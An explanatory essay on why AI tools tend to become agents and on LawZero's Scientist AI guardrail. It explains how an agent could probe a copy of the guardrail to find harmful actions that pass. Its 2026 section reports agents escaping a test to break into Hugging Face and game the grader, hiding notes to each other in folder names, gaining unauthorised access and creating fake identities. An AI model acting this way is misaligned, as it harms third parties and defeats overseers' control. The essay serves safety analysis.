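Chat assistants are also trained with rewards. For ChatGPT, released in late 2022, OpenAI rewarded a model for responses that human raters approved of. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio calls this alignment training and describes two other kinds of reinforcement learning that developers now use. In reasoning training, the model writes a private chain of thought and earns a reward for correctly solving a problem whose answer can be checked. In agentic training, the model uses software tools, interacts with people and earns a reward for completing tasks.

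Agentic training adds the most agency, because it rewards changes to files, servers and bookings. Alignment training adds less, because it rewards only approval, and reasoning training with a fixed answer key adds the least. Bengio says that a system trained with rewards keeps behaving "as if rewards were still coming" after training ends. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for this mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight.

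Tools and memory give a model more ways to act. In 2023, developers began connecting chat models to search engines and programs that run code, and hobbyists put GPT-4 in loops such as Auto-GPT. Memory lets a plan outlast a single conversation. If a model writes "try again on Friday", the plan ends with the conversation unless something saves the note. A text file that the scaffold pastes into every prompt is enough to preserve the plan.

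If someone wrote code to run a pure predictor in a loop with tools and memory, the predictor would already be part of an agent. Reward-based training makes the loop work much better, but it moves part of the goal from the code into the network, where it is harder to inspect. Companies have combined these steps, so a finished agent's behaviour doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Why agents tend to replace tools

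Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this development was to be expected, because agents are worth more than tools and learn better.

The argument about value uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If human review takes a fraction h of the total time, and the AI's part of the work becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

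Suppose a job takes an hour, half of it review. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the job to 33 minutes, which is only 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could at most double the pace. As the AI gets faster, removing the reviewer speeds up the job by a larger factor. At the start, it cuts the job from 60 minutes to 30. Once the AI is ten times faster, it cuts the job from 33 minutes to 3.

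Reviewers may also stop being useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

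Gwern's argument about learning is that a system gets better results if it can choose its own data and computations. Suppose a chemist knows that a compound breaks down at one of 1,024 possible temperatures. If she has to plan every test in advance, she needs 1,023 tests to be sure of finding the right temperature, but if she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she can halve the range every time and needs only 10. Gwern applies the same reasoning to a network's choice of which inputs to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

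### Where the two arguments hold

The argument about value depends heavily on h. It is strongest in work such as high-frequency trading, one of Gwern's examples, because a person who takes a second to approve a trade has already missed it. It is much weaker for the slow strategic decisions that Drexler thought people could keep for themselves. If one day of a 180-day project is review, removing the review saves about half a percent of the time.

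The argument about learning uses "agency" for several different things. Some of Gwern's examples, such as attention (giving more weight to some parts of the input), are already present in ordinary text predictors. A network that concentrates on one word in a sentence isn't trying to change anything outside its own calculation. Choosing experiments does affect the world, but the choice needn't come from a network with goals. A short program could use a predictor to estimate how much each possible test would reduce the uncertainty, then recommend the best one to the chemist. Bengio and colleagues similarly propose putting any agency that creative thought requires into the scaffold.

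The claim that an agent can always decline to act also applies only to the best possible agent. A real agent has to learn when to decline, and the agent at the gym had not learned this.

Companies have nevertheless gone in the direction Gwern predicted. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that the world is "demanding and building" agents, which Wiblin says was until recently the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI. Zvi's October 2026 newsletter, *AI #190*, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. It also reports that the amount of code written at the company is still rising exponentially, and that Anthropic has built its own replacement for the code-hosting service GitHub to manage it. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, since speeding up the writing of code makes the steps around it the bottleneck. But the revenue figure doesn't separate agents from chat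 assistants, and the newsletter describes agent retention rates as "okay but not great".

The market is therefore good evidence that customers want agents, but much weaker evidence that agents learn better. Nobody has trained a predictor like LawZero's at the scale of the leading models, so customers haven't been able to choose between a comparably large one and an agent. Reasoning training gives Gwern some support, because rewarding models for right answers has made them better even at answering questions. It could also support his opponents, because a reward based on a fixed answer key can improve a system's reasoning without rewarding any effect on the world.

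Bengio no longer relies on persuading people to do without agents. He told 80,000 Hours that a non-agentic predictor can first be used to check other companies' agents, and that LawZero's next step is to build an agent from the predictor. Software around the predictor would query it for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal.

### Tool AI as public policy

A company that keeps human review may lose business to a competitor that drops it, but neither gains an advantage if both have to keep it. Gwern allows that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. His argument about value therefore also supports a common rule requiring review, at least for people who think the risk of agents outweighs the lost speed.

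Bengio describes the race between companies and countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side cuts corners on safety because the others do. He told Wiblin that he wants a treaty under which countries develop advanced AI only in safe ways, don't use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. The treaty would allow any method with strong enough safety assurances, so it wouldn't ban agents outright. He also asks companies not to use untrusted AI systems to design their successors, which would in effect keep people in charge of an especially important task.

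A rule against loops would be hard to enforce, because anyone with access to a capable model can write a loop in an afternoon. Large-scale training is easier to regulate because it needs a lot of computing power. In the November 2026 CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says the need to stop is most acute in the computing resources used to train the next generation of models.

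Requiring a person to approve every action would be easier to write into law, but it might achieve little. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking one day's actions takes about 67 hours. The company has to hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or let people approve actions without reading them. Gwern thinks operational pressure was already leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve actions without scrutiny. If a reliable automatic check could pass 99 percent of the actions and refer the rest to a person, the daily review would take 40 minutes. LawZero hopes its predictor can serve as this check.

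### LawZero's guardrail

Fortune reported at LawZero's launch that Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail for AI agents. In the full design, the scaffold holds the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates what each action would cause. The developers specify a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the guardrail calculates

Δ = logit P(H | action) − logit P(H | fallback)

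where logit p is the log-odds of p and the fallback is what happens if the system withholds the action. If Δ is at or above a threshold α, the scaffold doesn't carry out the action.

In the gym example, let H be "another member loses a place without agreeing to it", and suppose H has a 1 percent chance of happening if the agent does nothing. Cancelling someone's reservation raises the chance to 99 percent, so Δ is 9.2. Asking the gym for help might raise it to 1.05 percent, because the staff could make a mistake, so Δ is about 0.05. With α set at 0.1, the guardrail blocks the cancellation and permits the request. The scaffold must then wait for someone to drop out, which has a 30 percent chance of success. The agent is less effective only because it can no longer take another member's place.

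Using log-odds makes the threshold stricter for rare harms. With an α of 0.1, a one-in-a-million chance of H can rise only to about 1.1 in a million, while a 50 percent chance can rise to 52.5 percent.

Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs the flaw, interrupts an essential service or opens a new security hole. The system could then permit the installation, ask for a different plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. Here too, withholding permission may not be the cautious option. If the agent has already taken the service offline to install the patch, blocking its next step leaves the service offline. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent needs a conservative default action for such cases.

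The design's main attraction is that people can read and audit the scaffold, including its goal and thresholds. But the code doesn't list the actions it will consider. An auditor could read every line of the gym loop without learning that it would cancel a stranger's reservation, because `propose` generates that idea while the program is running. Safety therefore depends on the guardrail's estimates and the choice of H. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand an optimizer would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They maintain that H needn't be perfect for their purposes, which is easier to accept for a system that releases probabilities than for one that searches for ways around the definition.

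A capable agent may also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop an agent that blindly proposes a few harmful actions, but an agent that can first test 100,000 of them on a copy of the guardrail will find about 10 that pass. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a smart policy trained separately from its guardrail could get past it in this way, much as jailbreaks get past the safeguards of current models. To prevent this, he proposes having the Predictor report a confidence level with each estimate, so that the system can reject unreliable ones, and building the agent from the Predictor itself.

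Building the agent from the Predictor removes the rival policy, but a scaffold that picks the action with the best estimate will still tend to pick one that the Predictor has overrated. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a 50 percent chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points in a random direction. The highest estimate will be about 66 percent, even though that action's actual chance of success is 50 percent. A scaffold that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm will likewise tend to pick one whose harm the Predictor has underestimated. Reporting uncertainty helps if the Predictor can identify which of its estimates are unreliable.

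### Outside the safety argument

The theorem by Bengio and colleagues applies to a single Predictor that releases or withholds probabilities, and it does not cover deliberate misuse. In the gym loop, the guardrail would be one extra line that whoever controls the code could delete. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He now thinks that people using AI to concentrate power may be an even more likely catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he sees a technical path to avoiding loss of control.

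The theorem also doesn't show that agents built on the Predictor are safe. Bengio said in April 2026 that the same kind of mathematics could give an agent similar guarantees, but the July paper leaves the requirements for more capable agents to future work. Until LawZero publishes that work, the theorem covers the guardrail's main component but not the agent that customers would buy.

It also does not cover several Predictors that interact. Suppose two electricity companies supply the same city, and each asks its own Predictor whether it can safely shut down a power line for repairs. Each Predictor correctly predicts that a shutdown is safe if the other line stays on, and that the other company is unlikely to choose the same night. But both companies then ask for the best night, get the same answer, and shut down their lines together, which leaves the city without power. The outage happens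 even though each guardrail has checked its own company's action and neither Predictor has a goal.

### Unauthorized actions in 2026

Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a configuration error connected their tests to the internet. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to support it.

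All these agents ran on models trained with rewards, and all had tools and a task. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic grader worked, so that answers they had reached by a shortcut would look legitimate. A predictor that only matches a fixed set of records has no such grader to satisfy after deployment. The incidents are therefore strong evidence about reward-trained agents with tools, but they don't show what a pure predictor would do. Imitation of people may have contributed, as Lu and Bengio suspect. To test that, researchers would need to run a model that has only been pre-trained in the same scaffold.

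The incidents do show how hard it is to list a system's affordances. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they discovered they could leave notes for one another in the service that installed software packages. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service for other reasons, and the agents started again by writing messages in folder names.

They also show that a guardrail's harm estimate depends on the information it gets about where its agent is. Anthropic's agents had instructions saying that they were in a simulation without internet access. Even a perfectly honest Predictor that received the same description would have estimated very little harm from breaking into what looked like a practice target. Lu and Bengio therefore want separate checks on the target's identity and the environment's state, along with a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through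 a one-way channel.

### LawZero's funding and current plans

LawZero started with US$30 million (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which LawZero (2026) plans to spend on more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*). Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, described the project as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". The money should pay for much larger experiments, but not for a frontier-scale model.

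LawZero's plans have also changed. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), a talk from April 2025, already described non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. In the November 2026 interview with CBS News, Bengio said that LawZero had shifted its research towards shorter-term goals because dangerous capabilities were arriving sooner than he had expected. It now wants to demonstrate a way of training AI that doesn't lead almost systematically to reward hacking. Reward hacking is a problem for systems trained to complete tasks, so this goal is closer to building a safer agent than a pure oracle.
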